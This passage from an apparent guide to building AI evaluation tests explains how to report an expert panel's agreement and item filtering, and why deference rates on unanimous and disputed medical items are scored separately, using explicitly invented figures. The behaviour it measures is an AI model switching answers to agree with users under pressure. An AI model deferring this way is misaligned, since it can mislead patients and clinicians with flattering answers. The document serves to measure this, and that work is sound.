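The table shows how this might look for the invented pool of 1,000 items described earlier, of which three reviewers keep 751. The reasons for removal and the panel details are also invented.

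| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Panel | Three physicians (two general practitioners and a neurosurgeon), who answered separately |
| Agreement before filtering | Unanimous on 751 of 1,000 items (75.1%) |
| Items removed, with the reason | 249: missing fact (90), unclear wording (40), both options reasonable (70), each side calls the other mistaken (49) |
| Deference rate on unanimous items | 13.3% |
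| Deference rate on disputed items | 28.0% |

The second invented model from the same example defers on 18.5% of the unanimous items and 13.3% of the disputed ones, so reporting both scores would correct the misleading ranking from the unanimous items alone.

The scores for unanimous and disputed items have to use the same measure and the same kind of pressure, because otherwise a gap between them could come from the method. The test builder can add measures that need an answer key, such as the share of harmful changes, but only for the unanimous items. For disputed items, the builder can usefully add a measure of how much the model's answers differ when users state opposite opinions, as long as the report also shows how the model responds to real clinical facts.

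The 249 items were removed for different reasons, which affect what a deference rate on them means. A high rate on the 40 unclear items might mean only that the model misunderstood the question. The builder should repair the items that can be repaired, send them back for review and calculate the second score on the items that remain disputed. Reporting the two kinds of remaining dispute separately would also help, because a model that switches between options every specialist considers reasonable is probably less dangerous than one that switches to an option half the specialists think is a mistake.

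The report should list the panel's specialties because the triage study showed that different groups of physicians can be unanimous about different cases. Agreement before filtering has to be measured using the physicians' initial, independent answers.

*Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* gives several of these details for an entrance test that asks applicants how they would respond to difficult situations. A panel of 102 experts and 20 student representatives reviewed the questions. The researchers kept an item if at least 70% of the ratings fell on the same side of the scale, appropriate or inappropriate. They report keeping 412 items and removing 176, so even this looser rule excluded 30% of the items.

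A second score, for disputed items, is useful only if the test has enough of them. In the radiology test by Geduk and colleagues, the filter would have removed seven cases, so a single case would change the score on disputed items by 14 percentage points. Even with 50 disputed items and a deference rate of 28%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 12 points. Epstein had only five open questions per model and therefore reported one combined result for all 28 models without ranking them. A test builder with very few disputed items could also combine results across models, or write more disputed items.
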